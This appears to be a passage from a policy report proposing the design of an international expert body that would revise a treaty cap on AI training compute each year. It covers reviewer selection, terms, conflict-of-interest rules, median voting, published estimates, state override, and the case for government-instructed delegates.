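In the design below, 15 full-time reviewers would publish a new estimate every year. Governments would already have chosen which capability to restrict and how certain they wanted to be that the cap covered it. The evidence for some of the design's rules is fairly good, but much of the design is inferred from bodies that do different work.

| Choice | Proposed rule | Support |
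|---|---|---|
| Selection | Open call, outside screening, and a limited right for states to strike out candidates | Evidence that open calls widen the field; inference that they reduce bias |
| Term | One five-year term | Evidence against reappointment; inference on the length |
| Employer | No job or shares at a developer and no government post during the term | Evidence that banning financial interests is not enough; inference on the wider ban |
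| Recusal | Only from decisions about one developer or training run | Inference |
| Voting | Median of sealed estimates, entered into a formula | Calculation and evidence from fisheries; no test in AI |
| Published reasons | Two estimates, with and without secret evidence | Inference |
| Override | Two-thirds of states, with published reasons | Inference, partly from other political bodies |

#### Choosing and employing the reviewers

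The UN panel shows that an open call can attract a large field and that governments can approve a list without having their own seats. It is too new to show whether members chosen this way are less biased. A panel of scientists from outside the UN and the governments should screen candidates and publish its criteria, which would partly answer the American complaint about transparency. Each state could then reject, say, two candidates without giving reasons. Ukraine could have used this right against one person and still voted for the rest. The number of rejections would have to be small, because a state with an unlimited number could remove everyone except its own supporters.

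No more than two reviewers should have ties to the same country, whether through nationality or their main employer over the previous five years. A French citizen who had spent those years at an American company would count towards both countries' limits. At most four of the 15 reviewers could then have ties to the United States or China.

A single term without reappointment has the strongest evidence of any choice here, because favouritism on the European Court of Human Rights fell after the court ended reappointment. The evidence does not establish how long the term should be. A more settled field might suit a term longer than five years, but reviewers' knowledge of training methods will become outdated quickly. If three reviewers were replaced each year, the body would regularly gain people with recent experience.

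The ban on outside jobs should cover governments as well as developers. The Clean Development Mechanism banned financial interests, but its board still showed signs of favouritism (see "Measured favouritism toward home countries and allies"). Without other jobs, reviewers would need full salaries from the treaty body. They would also have to sell any shares in AI companies, and should wait perhaps two years before joining a developer or taking a government post connected with AI. No study discussed here tests such a waiting period. The wait would deter some excellent candidates, because AI companies pay far more than a treaty body could.

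These rules would keep out the people who know the newest methods best. The reviewers could still question them as witnesses, much as industry observers advise ICAO's Air Navigation Commission without deciding what it recommends. The body should also have enough computing power for its own experiments. It could train small models with methods from different years and compare how much computation each needed to reach the same score. The results might not hold for the largest models, but they would give reviewers some evidence that no developer controlled.

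#### Recusal and voting

Recusal would not work for the annual estimate, because a general cap affects every country with a developer. A rule that removed everyone who is an American or Chinese national, or whose main employer is American or Chinese, would exclude at least 12 of the UN panel's 40 members, including many who understand the companies' work. Reviewers should withdraw only when the question concerns a particular company, such as whether one of its training runs broke the cap. In those cases, a reviewer who used to work for the company should withdraw even if she has sold all her shares in it.

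For the annual estimate, each reviewer would submit a sealed figure and the body would use the median, which a biased minority can move only slightly ("How voting rules limit or magnify national bias"). The limit on national ties would make it harder for one country to assemble a majority.

A formula agreed in advance would turn the median into the new cap, much as the tuna commission's formula sets catch limits ("Government scientists negotiating a technical number"). If the reviewers missed their deadline, the previous year's factor would apply again, so nobody could keep the old cap by delaying the review. The reviewers would vote on definitions, since these have no median, and a change would need ten of the 15 votes.

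#### Publishing reasons and overriding the result

The reviewers should publish two medians, one based only on public evidence and one that also includes what developers had shown them in confidence. If the first was 2.7 and the second 3.4, governments would know how much of the cut depended on evidence they could not see. They would learn little about anybody's methods from a single number. Two or three outside scientists with security clearance could check the confidential part and report whether the reasoning was sound.

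The body should publish each reviewer's estimate but withhold her name until at least several years after she leaves, so that her government can't easily punish her for a strict estimate. Once the names are published, researchers could compare each reviewer's estimates with her country's interests and with later evidence. Few of the older bodies have allowed such a direct test of bias.

The new cap would take effect after 60 days unless two-thirds of the member states voted publicly to suspend it and gave their reasons. If they did, the reviewers would have to reconsider the cap. Similarly, in the EU, a changed threshold applies unless a political body objects. Few states have large developers, so those that do would need the support of many others to reach two-thirds. The World Heritage Committee shows that requiring a large majority offers no protection if nearly every government benefits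 from leniency. Interests in AI are more divided, but countries without developers might sell their votes for cheap access to models or chips.

The scientists would control the estimate of how much algorithms had improved, but elected governments would still decide how much risk to accept. At a review every few years, governments could loosen the cap by openly choosing a less cautious target. They would then have to tell their citizens that they accepted more risk, and could not pretend that algorithms had improved less than they had.

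### The case for an instructed body

A treaty on AI training depends on the United States and China, which may never accept limits set by people they cannot instruct. A somewhat loose cap that both obey would be safer than an accurate one that either ignores. If their own delegates negotiated each revision, both governments would find it harder to disown the result because they would have approved it.

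Delegates could also make bargains that independent reviewers could not, such as accepting a lower cap in return for inspections of a rival's data centres. The wide range in Ho and colleagues' estimate leaves a lot to political judgment, as the choice of detection threshold did in the 1958 nuclear talks. And governments may be more willing to show secret methods to a few cleared officials, who face prosecution at home if they leak them, than to experts from many countries.

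Making reviewers independent might achieve little. In Geneva in 1959, the American scientists backed their government as consistently as the more tightly instructed Soviet scientists. If reviewers from rival countries will disagree along national lines anyway, it may be more honest to call them delegates and hold their governments responsible for the outcome.

These arguments are strong for the first agreement, in which governments must settle the initial cap, the rules on access and the amount of risk they will accept. They are weaker for the yearly revisions. If both delegations must agree to change the cap, either can keep the old one by refusing. At the rate that Ho and colleagues found, each year of deadlock would let developers get about 2.8 times as much out of the same computation. Each government could also defend its refusal with a figure from the plausible range.

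If the two countries rejected independent reviewers, their delegates could still agree at the start that the cap would fall by a fixed factor every year unless both sides consented to change the factor. The factor would probably be wrong, but neither side could keep a loose cap just by waiting.
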